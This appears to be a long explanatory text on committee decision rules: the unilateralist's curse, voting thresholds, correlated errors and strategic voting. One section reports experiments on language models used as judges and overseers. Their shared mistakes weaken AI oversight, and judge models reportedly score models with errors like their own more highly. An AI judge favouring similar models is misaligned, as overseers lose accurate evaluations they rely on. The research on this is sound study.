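If seven laboratories could each run the virus experiment and could not consult one another, one laboratory's approval would be enough (k = 1), and only their personal bars could change. With every bar at 0.84, the loss is 79. Raising every bar to 3.66 reduces the loss to 0.93, almost entirely by preventing outbreaks. But a good experiment would then go ahead only 16% of the time, compared with 71% under the best vote.

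Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such agents should be, under the same bell-curve assumptions as in their comparison of strategies. Agents act if their estimate exceeds a bar T. The best bar, T_opt(N), maximises the average of

V* × (1 − F(T − V*)^N)

where V* is the initiative's true value and F(T − V*) is the chance that one agent's estimate falls below the bar. A lone agent should use a bar of 0. The best bar is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, and the same calculation gives about 1.14 for five and 1.32 for seven.

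When either of two agents can start the initiative alone, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54. An agent whose estimate is exactly 0.54 should expect a true value of only 0.27, because the prior is centred on 0 and the estimate's error has the same spread as the prior. The agent's choice matters only if the other agent holds back, which means the other estimate was below 0.54. Allowing for that lowers the expected value to 0. When either agent can block the initiative, the same reasoning applies in reverse, and each should proceed unless its estimate is below −0.54.

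With four agents, raising each agent's bar from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone undertakes an initiative with V* = −1 from 50% to 9%. An initiative with V* = 1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. With five agents, the average payoff rises from 0.21 to 0.33, close to the 0.35 that a majority vote gives.

To use T_opt(N), each agent must know the prior, the distribution of the errors and the number of agents. They must also know that the errors are independent and that the others are using the same strategy. Mistakes about these can undo much of the benefit. If twenty agents each believe they are one of four and set their bars at 1, someone undertakes the initiative with V* = −1 about 37% of the time. If only one of four agents raises the bar and the others act on any positive estimate, this happens 42% of the time, not much better than the 50% when none of them raises it. Bostrom and colleagues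 doubt that people could apply the method in practice, since few can do the reasoning and the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number.

Agents who adopt the best shared strategy have no reason to abandon it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proves this for agents who have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given evidence and cannot communicate. Suppose one agent could improve the expected result by changing strategy alone. Because the agents are identical, any of them could make the same improvement. If they all changed very slightly in that direction, the small gains would add up, so the original strategy could not have been the best shared one.

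Judges with only a yes-or-no impression can't raise their bar, so they must leave part of the decision to chance. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of 15 scientists who could each publish a paper. Their impressions are right 75% of the time, and the paper is equally likely to be good or harmful. If publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one, a scientist with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time.

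A harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every scientist with a favourable impression publishes. As the number of scientists grows, the first figure approaches 42% and the second approaches 100%. However, a good paper fails to appear 18% of the time. With a majority vote, each error would occur less than 2% of the time.

Armstrong suggests that agents might do better still if someone could assign them different roles, as they would in this example. If the scientists had agreed in advance that one of them would decide, the group would make each error 25% of the time, lowering the average from 30% to 25%. Armstrong also shows that strategies involving chance are only weakly stable. One scientist could start publishing after every favourable impression without changing the expected result, as long as the other 14 kept to the plan. If all 15 did so, they would again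 publish almost every harmful paper.

How strict a judge's own bar should be also depends on what other checks exist. In the 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong contrasts the malaria researcher, whose drug still faces many later checks, with the designer of leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect and regulate pollution, so the designer should have taken much more care because anyone else was unlikely to catch the mistake. Armstrong applies the same reasoning to large technology companies, which can release a product to many people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large group, governments may be unable to remove it through regulation, so the company should not rely on its own first impression. A small company can worry less, because regulators are more likely to be able to withdraw its product later.

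## Correcting for errors the judges share

The thresholds calculated so far all rely on the seven judges making their mistakes independently. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they aren't really seven judges. Perhaps six of them trusted the seventh's summary of the safety data. In that case they all give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. The probability that all seven approve is then

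- for a good experiment, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8^7 = 0.269
- for a bad experiment, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2^7 = 0.020

Correcting for shared errors lowers the likelihood ratio of seven approvals from 16,384 to about 13. Seven independent judges would all approve a bad experiment once in 78,000 cases, but these judges do so about once in 50.

At κ = 100, every k-of-7 rule is now worse than refusing every experiment. Copying lets through at least 2% of bad experiments at any threshold, which adds at least 2 to the loss, while refusing everything has a loss of only 1. Six approvals is still the best threshold, but its loss is 2.43 instead of 0.46. It beats refusing everything only if the chance of copying is below 2.7%.

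A six-to-one vote still has a likelihood ratio of 1,024, because the judges cannot all have copied one another if they split. In theory the laboratory could go ahead on six approvals and refuse on seven, for a loss of 0.70. That rule works only if either all the judges copy or none do. If there is a one-in-ten chance that six judges copy one another while the seventh thinks independently, a six-to-one vote has a ratio of about 21, and no possible vote justifies going ahead.

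Adding judges makes unanimity less convincing after a point:

| Number of judges, all approving | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a one-in-ten chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 21 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 13 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 9 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 4.5 |

Twenty independent judges would almost never all agree, even about a good experiment. If all twenty do agree, they have probably copied one another, and their approval gives little more evidence than one judge's would.

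In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) find the same pattern in police line-ups. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the police run the line-up badly, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Even if this happens in only one line-up in 10,000, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three who all agree. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted any defendant whom all its judges voted to condemn. The Talmud gives a different reason, that a sentence must wait a day in case new points emerge for the defence.

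### A factor common to all the judges

Judges rarely copy each other outright. More often they share some of their evidence and differ in the rest. Li and Hai model this by splitting the noise in each judge's score into two parts:

noise = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × the judge's own noise

W is the common factor, which has the same value for all the judges in a given case, while each judge's own noise is independent. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two judges' scores, given whether the experiment is good or bad. Changing ρ doesn't change each judge's accuracy, so each of the seven judges still approves 80% of good experiments and 20% of bad ones.

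Take a bad experiment and ρ = 0.5. If W is 0, each judge approves with probability 12%. If W is 2, perhaps because a misleading animal study makes the virus look harmless, each approves with probability 79%, almost as often as if the experiment were good. For the panel of seven, the results are:

| ρ | A majority is wrong | All seven approve a bad experiment | Likelihood ratio of seven approvals | Best choice at κ = 100 | Loss |
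|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0.001% | 16,384 | 6 of 7 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 0.11% | 271 | 7 of 7 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 1.4% | 31 | always refuse | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4 | always refuse | 1 |

Shared errors weaken the veto rule most because its safety comes from multiplying seven small probabilities. If half of all bad experiments fool each judge 10% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average is still 20%. But all seven judges would approve more than eight times as often as if the rate were always 20%, almost entirely because of the more deceptive half. The one-actor rule is meant to let through good actions that most judges underrate, so it fails when something makes all the judges underrate the same action. Li and Hai prove that as ρ rises, the veto rule always lets through more bad actions and the one-actor rule always misses more good ones.

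Shared error also changes the best threshold. At κ = 10, the best threshold for seven independent judges is five approvals. If ρ is 0.5, that rule has a loss of 1.03, slightly worse than refusing everything, while requiring all seven approvals reduces the loss to 0.70. At κ = 100, the six-vote rule is worse than refusing everything even if ρ is only 0.2, with a loss of 1.15.

### Why more judges stop helping

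In a very large panel, the judges' own noise averages out, but W does not. The majority is wrong whenever W is unfavourable enough to put the typical judge on the wrong side of the bar. If each judge is right with probability p, above one half, this happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 this is Φ(−1.19), or 11.7%. One judge errs 20% of the time, seven judges 14.0%, and no number of similar judges can get below 11.7%.

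Changing the threshold cannot remove this floor. Li and Hai prove that when errors are correlated on both good and bad cases, no way of combining the votes brings both kinds of error down to zero. For the virus experiment at ρ = 0.5, the best threshold with an unlimited number of judges would be about 97% approval, and the loss would still be 0.86, compared with 0.46 for seven independent judges.

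If the panel's size is fixed and ρ approaches 1, the judges' scores are nearly the same, so they almost always vote together. Every k then gives the same result as asking one judge. In the virus experiment, following that judge's advice would result in a loss of 20.2.

### When a divided vote is better evidence

The table above uses the same ρ for good and bad experiments. Li and Hai prove that when the two correlations are equal, more approvals are always stronger evidence that an experiment is good, so a threshold is still the right kind of rule. But the correlations may well differ. Good experiments can have various minor flaws that worry different judges, while a bad experiment that gets past one judge may have a flaw that all of them miss.

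Suppose ρ is 0.2 for good experiments and 0.8 for bad ones:

| Approvals out of seven | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.038 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 0.296 | 0.039 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 0.310 | 0.061 | 5.1 |

Seven approvals are now weaker evidence than six, because judges in this case tend to miss a danger together, and a single refusal is a sign that they have not done so. Li and Hai find that in very large panels the best rule may be to go ahead only when the share of approvals lies within a range and to refuse when it is lower or higher, which no k-of-N rule can do.

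A laboratory could hardly announce that a seventh approval will block a proposal, because a judge who favoured the proposal could then help it by voting no. The laboratory could instead treat a unanimous vote as a reason to check what the judges relied on before going ahead.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's jury theorem to correlated votes in 1992. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha's conditions for a majority to outperform its average member depend on the voters' average competence and their overall dependence. Negative correlation can make a majority more accurate than independence would, because one voter's mistake tends to coincide with another's correct answer. In a second paper, published in 1993, Ladha used a shared hidden component much like W.

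Berg (1993) took up the same problem in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*. A follow-up, *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting* (Berg, 1996), replaces the binomial distribution behind Condorcet's figures with two extensions of it, one of which isolates the effect of correlation between pairs of voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) use assumptions they consider more defensible than independence to prove that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

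In other models, jurors sometimes follow an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that influence into standard measures of correlation, so results from one kind of model can be used in the other. For example, if two judges each independently follow the same outside adviser 30% of the time, and the adviser is as accurate as they are, their errors have a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

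Survey statisticians have a formula for turning such a correlation into an effective number of judges. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r, so the panel is worth

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

However many judges a panel has, it is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, where r is the correlation between the judges' yes-or-no mistakes. This is lower than ρ, the correlation between their underlying scores. For the virus panel, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to an r of 0.29, so the seven judges are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and adding more such judges could never raise that above 3.4.

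The effective number cannot be used to choose k, because panels with the same r can behave very differently. The two models of shared error show this for seven judges:

| | One-in-ten chance that all copy | Common factor with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between mistakes, r | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of judges | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A majority is wrong | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of seven approvals | 13 | 271 |
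| Best k-of-7 rule at κ = 100 | none beats refusing | 7 of 7 |

Occasional wholesale copying harms a majority vote less than a weak common factor does, but it is far more dangerous for a panel that relies on unanimity. A panel facing a possible catastrophe therefore needs to know how often all its judges fail at once, which can't be calculated from an average correlation.

### An experiment with 28 language models

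Li and Hai tested their model on AI systems, which can judge thousands of cases cheaply. They used 28 language models, of which 20 have freely downloadable weights and eight run on their developers' or other companies' servers. The models had to approve or reject items in four tasks:

- 400 claims, each with a passage that supports or refutes it
- 400 solutions to mathematical problems, half with a planted arithmetic error
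- 357 computer programs, 157 with a planted bug that made them fail a test
- 400 answers to general questions, either true or a plausible misconception

Every model judged every item four times, once with randomness minimised and three times with some randomness added. This produced 174,384 votes. Li and Hai estimated approval rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items, used these estimates to choose thresholds for committees of three to nine judges, and measured the results on the even-numbered items. They repeated this for values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

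The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority voting. Choosing k from κ and the approval rates, as if the judges were independent, reduced it to 52.50, and accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77. The total reduction was 15.7%, and about four fifths of it came from the first step. A group that knows the weights of the two errors and its judges' error rates, but not the correlations, can therefore get most of the benefit, at least when the weights are broadly similar. The second step gave a small but statistically clear improvement and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. With the correlations included, Li and Hai's predictions of each rule's loss explained 97% of the variation on the test items, compared with 84% when they assumed independence.

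Asking the same model repeatedly was almost useless. The median correlation between its runs was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. Among the downloadable models, those from different families had an average ρ of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. If each judge is 80% accurate and ρ is 0.6, the majority would be wrong 14% of the time even with infinitely many judges. After Li and Hai adjusted for differences in ability and task, models from the same family were no more correlated than models from different families.

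Larger committees helped a little in three of the tasks. In checking claims, for example, going from three models to 25 reduced the loss from 0.245 to 0.194. But in mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921.

These results come from benchmark questions with known answers, and the same benchmarks supplied both the estimation and test items. The correlations were also hard to estimate. Li and Hai could not calculate them for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, and they had to adjust about three quarters of the correlation tables to make them mathematically consistent. The largest κ they tried was 4, far below the 100 used in the virus experiment. At 100, ignoring even a modest correlation can make a vote worse than no vote.

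### Other evidence from language models

Several other groups have found that language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

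Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member, whereas a majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a majority vote on another. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and some of the sentences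 were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models read a sentence differently from most people.

Newer and more capable models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models on choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models were equivalent to 3.5, although each judge was much less accurate.

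*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

It is less clear whether step-by-step reasoning reduces the errors models share. In Kohli's test, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Li and Hai found that it lowered the correlation among downloadable models checking claims and general answers, but made no clear difference among leading models.

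### Detecting shared error

Accurate judges agree often because they are usually right, so frequent agreement alone is not a sign of shared error. Two independent judges who are each correct 90% of the time will agree in 82% of cases. A more useful test is whether judges are wrong together more often than they would be if they were independent. A panel needs cases with known answers to run this test, and should run it separately on good and bad cases.

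Seven independent judges would almost never all approve a bad experiment, so even one such mistake in a few hundred past cases would be strong evidence that the judges share errors. With a one-in-ten chance of copying, at least one unanimous mistake would appear in 100 bad cases 87% of the time. Hossain and colleagues likewise suggest using about 100 trusted cases to choose between voting methods.

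High stakes require much more evidence. To be 95% confident that the chance of copying is below 2.7%, the limit for the six-vote rule at κ = 100, the laboratory would need a record of about 550 bad experiments, none of them unanimously approved. Few laboratories have such a record. They could add to it by sending the panel proposals with planted flaws, much as Li and Hai planted bugs in programs, but whoever plants the flaws may share the judges' blind spots.

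Even when the correct answers are unknown, judges may share errors if they are unanimous more often than independent judges would be. Seven independent judges with 80% accuracy would be unanimous in 21% of cases, but with ρ = 0.5 they would be unanimous in 46%. Easy cases also produce unanimity, so a high rate is only a reason to investigate. In Kohli's data, differences in difficulty explained no more than about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

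Low correlation can be misleading too. Hossain and colleagues relabelled some cases so that judges who were sensitive to the order of the two responses got them wrong. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Averaging the correlation over all pairs of judges had hidden a group that failed together. Comparing the judges' mistakes case by case can reveal such a group.

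A panel can also ask its judges what they relied on. If all seven experts' votes depend on the same animal study, their agreement can't protect the laboratory if that study is wrong.

### Raising the threshold or adding different judges

Raising k helps only while the additional approvals provide enough evidence to outweigh κ. With ρ = 0.5, unanimous approval from the seven judges has a likelihood ratio of 31. That justifies a stricter rule at κ = 10, but at κ = 100 even unanimous approval is too weak, so the laboratory needs different evidence.

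Suppose the laboratory adds two outside experts who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of each other's and of the panel's. It should then go ahead if both experts and at least six of the original seven judges approve. This rule reduces the loss to 0.75, whereas even an unlimited number of judges like the original seven could reduce it only to 0.86. Four independent judges who must all agree would give about the same loss as this rule, so the original seven contribute only about as much as two independent experts.

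The outsiders' votes deserve more weight than the original judges' votes. If the laboratory counts all approvals equally, it must require all nine, which gives a loss of 0.77. Requiring any eight would be worse than refusing everything, because a proposal could pass with the support of all seven original judges and only one outsider.

Judges that fail independently are hard to find. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's company and family are weak predictors of whether it will fail independently, and recommends testing how the models behave. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

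Mixing stronger and weaker models worked better in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, because the smaller models made more mistakes of their own. On a second dataset, where the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did best. An independent judge is therefore worth adding only if the voting rule takes that judge's accuracy into account.

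*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives a small example from checking documents and code for 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the different model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

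For the virus experiment, the best additional judge may be someone who repeats the animal study or tests the virus by another method. Seven more readers of the original study would raise N to 14 but wouldn't make the study any less likely to be wrong.

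## Checking whether judges will vote as they see it

Every threshold so far assumes that judges vote honestly, approving when their own evidence looks favourable and refusing when it does not. Judges who share the laboratory's goal may have a reason to vote differently. A judge's vote matters only when it decides the outcome, and in that case the judge can infer something about what the other judges saw.

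Suppose the virus experiment goes ahead if any one of the seven judges approves it, and one judge has a favourable impression. That judge's approval matters only if the other six refuse, because otherwise the experiment goes ahead anyway. If those six voted honestly, the evidence is then one favourable impression against six unfavourable ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/1,024, so the judge should refuse even at κ = 1.

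Under the veto rule, a judge's refusal changes the outcome only if all six others approve. Six favourable impressions and one unfavourable one have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024, above the panel's κ of 100. A judge with an unfavourable impression should therefore approve.

Neither judge needs to know how the others voted. Each only has to ask what must be true for the vote to count.

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out that most proofs of Condorcet's theorem had assumed honest voting. They showed that honest voting may not be rational even when everyone wants the better option to win. In their model, honest voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one voter could do better by changing only their own strategy.

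There is a simple test for when it is one. Under a k-of-N rule, a vote is decisive when exactly k − 1 of the other judges approve. Honest voting is then an equilibrium if

likelihood ratio of k − 1 approvals ≤ κ ≤ likelihood ratio of k approvals

The left-hand condition makes it right to refuse after an unfavourable impression, and the right-hand one makes it right to approve after a favourable one. Together, they are also the condition for k to be the best threshold. At κ = 100, only the six-vote rule meets both, because the ratio is 64 for five approvals and 1,024 for six. A laboratory that chooses the best threshold for honest judges therefore also gives them a reason to vote honestly, as long as they accept its κ and make independent errors.

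### Juries that must be unanimous

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out what jurors would do when honest voting fails this test. Suppose a jury must be unanimous to convict. If the other jurors vote honestly, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should vote to convict, for the same reason as under the veto rule. But if every juror did this, they would all vote to convict whatever they thought. Their votes would then carry no information, so each juror should go back to following their own impression.

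In equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant guilty vote to convict. Those who think the defendant innocent also vote to convict some of the time, at the rate that leaves them indifferent between the two votes.

Suppose twelve jurors are each right 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad. In equilibrium, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent votes to convict 81% of the time.

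| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Jury convicts an innocent defendant | Jury acquits a guilty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | honestly | 1 in 240 million | 93% |
| 12 of 12 | in equilibrium | 14% | 37% |
| 7 of 12 | honestly, which is also an equilibrium | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Requiring unanimity is meant to protect the innocent, but it convicts them about 35 times as often as a simple majority would. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) reports the same pattern in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's own example, where, for a jury of fixed size, unanimity convicts more innocent defendants than a majority or any supermajority short of unanimity.

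Adding jurors does not help. A juror who thinks the defendant innocent is indifferent between convicting and acquitting only if the other votes together have a likelihood ratio of exactly 4, which cancels that juror's own impression. This holds with 11 other jurors or 1,000, so each extra juror only makes every vote less informative. In a very large jury, the two error rates level off at about 16% and 37%.

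If judges vote strategically and the required share is fixed below 100%, the chances of approving a bad action and of blocking a good one both shrink to zero as the jury grows. A large group decides well when the required share lies between the judges' approval rates for bad and good actions, and strategic judges change how they vote until it does. Suppose an action needs approval from 90% of 1,000 judges, each 80% accurate. If they voted honestly, a good action would get about 80% approval and fail. In equilibrium, judges with unfavourable impressions approve often enough that a good action gets more than 90% approval and a bad one gets less.

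### Rational agents under the one-actor rule

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* applies this model to people who can each act alone. If the others act on every favourable impression, a rational agent holds back. If the others never act, being decisive reveals nothing about what they think, and an agent whose impression is strong enough should act. In the symmetric equilibrium, agents with a favourable impression act with some probability a. If each is right with probability p, then a solves

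(p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − pa) ÷ (1 − (1 − p)a))^(N − 1) = κ

The first factor is the agent's own favourable impression. The second is the evidence that none of the other N − 1 agents has acted. For seven judges with 80% accuracy, the results are:

| κ | Chance of acting on a favourable impression | False go-ahead | Missed benefit | Loss | Loss if all act on their impressions | Loss under the best k-of-7 rule |
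|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 79 | 0.46 |

At κ = 1, rational caution cuts the rate of false go-aheads from 79% to 37%, but under a majority vote, false go-aheads and missed benefits would each occur only 3.3% of the time. As the number of agents grows, the false go-ahead rate under rational caution stays near 37% instead of approaching 100%, while the rate of missed benefits rises to about 16%.

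At κ = 100, one favourable impression has a likelihood ratio of only 4, so nobody acts, and the group avoids every outbreak but never gets a vaccine. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that suitably rational agents lift the curse, which may be too generous according to the forum post. For the virus experiment, both views are partly right. The excess of harmful action disappears, but the group still does about twice as badly as it would with a six-vote rule.

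### How much strategic voting matters for the panel

The same calculation gives an equilibrium for every threshold at κ = 100:

| k | What each judge does in equilibrium | False go-ahead | Missed benefit | Loss | Loss if all vote honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | never approves | 0 | 1 | 1 | 79, 42 or 15 |
| 4 | approves 41% of the time after a favourable impression | 0.0013 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 3.37 |
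| 5 | approves 93% of the time after a favourable impression | 0.0034 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 6 | votes honestly | 0.00037 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 7 | also approves 13% of the time after an unfavourable impression | 0.00024 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Strategic voting never raises the loss in this table. Andrew McLennan gave the general reason in 1998. When judges share a goal, the best strategy they could all follow is an equilibrium, and it is at least as good as honest voting. This resembles Armstrong's result for agents who can each act alone.

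A laboratory that assumes honest votes when setting its threshold can overestimate how much an extra approval helps. If judges voted honestly, moving from six approvals to seven would make false go-aheads 29 times rarer. With strategic judges, it makes them only about a third rarer, because each judge relies on the other six and approves some experiments that look bad.

There are also useless equilibria. Duggan and Martinelli note that under any rule short of unanimity, every judge might approve every action. No single vote could then change the outcome, so no judge would have a reason to vote differently. McLennan shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the judges still have to settle on it.

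Shared errors weaken the case for voting against one's own evidence. Under the veto rule, a lone doubter should give way if the other six judges approved independently, because their approvals are such strong evidence. But when the six may have copied one another, as in the earlier example, a six-to-one vote has a likelihood ratio of only about 21, well below the required 100, so the doubter should refuse.

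### Evidence that comes in degrees

It is hard to imagine a juror voting at random, and Duggan and Martinelli show that this randomness comes from allowing jurors only two possible impressions of the evidence. When they let evidence vary continuously, each juror votes to convict if the evidence is stronger than some threshold, and only a juror whose evidence falls exactly on the threshold is indifferent. The threshold falls as the rule requires more votes to convict, so each juror becomes readier to convict.

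Their equilibrium condition is the same equation that gave the best common bar for each threshold of the virus panel. Judges who share a goal and reason about decisive votes could therefore reach those bars without instructions, but each would need to know κ, the approval rates and what the others were doing.

Duggan and Martinelli also find that unanimity still fails in large juries. In their example, the strength of the evidence follows an exponential distribution. If evidence against guilty defendants is on average four times as strong as evidence against innocent ones, and wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals matter equally, a jury that needs unanimity to convict will convict 16% of innocent defendants and acquit 37% of guilty ones, whatever its size. Adding a juror makes every juror willing to convict on weaker evidence, by just enough to leave the error rates unchanged.

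They call this result fully general, but their proof requires a limit on how strongly any evidence can point to innocence. The bell curves used for the virus panel have no such limit. A judge may see a score so alarming that it outweighs any number of approvals, and judges in a large panel can refuse only in such cases. Unanimity then improves slowly as the panel grows. At κ = 100 and with the best bars, its loss is 0.57 for seven judges and about 0.31 for 21. How badly a large unanimous panel performs therefore depends on whether one member can have nearly conclusive evidence of danger.

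### Talking first, and second chances

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) argues that the simple models leave out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree may produce a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Coughlan finds that when either feature is added, there are general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity has the lowest chance of error of any voting rule.

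Talking before the vote helps. Suppose the seven judges first report their impressions in a non-binding straw poll. If they share a goal, none of them gains by misleading the others. Everyone then knows how many impressions were favourable, and they all want to go ahead if there were at least six. They all vote the same way, so the loss is 0.46 whether the official threshold is one, four or seven. To keep their errors independent, the judges should write down their impressions before any discussion.

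Duggan and Martinelli point out that one straw poll is enough when each judge has only a yes-or-no impression. But a few rounds of yes-or-no polling cannot convey all of the evidence when it varies in strength.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) allows any form of discussion before the vote and does not require the jurors to share a goal. Every threshold from 2 to N−1 then allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes, because once the group has agreed to vote one way, a single member who votes differently cannot change the result. Under a unanimity rule one member can, so fewer outcomes are possible. The finding covers only which outcomes are possible, and some of those are bad, so a panel that talks freely may still need a good threshold to help it reach a good decision.

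Mistrials work by making a refusal less final. Suppose a refusal under the veto rule sends the virus experiment to a slower review that always gets the right answer. A mistaken refusal then only delays the experiment. If the delay reduces the vaccine's value by 5%, a mistaken refusal is a twentieth as harmful as before, so κ rises from 100 to 2,000. The 1,024 to 1 evidence from six approvals and one refusal no longer justifies approval, so a judge with doubts should refuse. Honest voting is an equilibrium here if the delay reduces the vaccine's value by between about 0.6% and 10%. If the reduction is smaller, judges should send even promising experiments for review.

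### Do people vote this way?

In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen himself calls the theory an abstract model and "not a claim about how people actually reason". He also says that several obstacles lie between the paper and any reform of jury law.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of volunteers making jury-like decisions. They varied whether a group had three or six members, whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether members could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

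The theory also predicts that jurors will vote to convict against their own impression more often in larger groups. If jurors are right 70% of the time and both errors are equally bad, the equilibrium rate is 31% in a group of three and 65% in a group of six.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the experiment's group decisions fitted the theory less well than its individual votes did. Unanimity makes this likely, because small differences in each member's behaviour multiply across the group. If members of the six-person group voted against their impressions 50% of the time instead of 65%, they would convict an innocent defendant 8% of the time instead of 19%. The post also cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003) on American federal auctions, where firms seemed to allow for the winner's curse.

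A panel cannot safely assume that its judges will vote honestly or that they will vote fully strategically. The threshold that works best for honest judges has the advantage that strategic judges would vote the same way under it. If a panel has to use some other rule, such as a veto written into a treaty, it should calculate its error rates under both assumptions.

### Judges who are keener than the rule-maker

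The best threshold no longer matches honest voting when the judges do not accept the laboratory's κ. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, ask what rule an organisation should use if its judges are all keener to go ahead than it is. They allow any procedure, including consulting the judges one at a time, and prove that none does better than the best rule based on the number of approvals, though that rule may not be a threshold.

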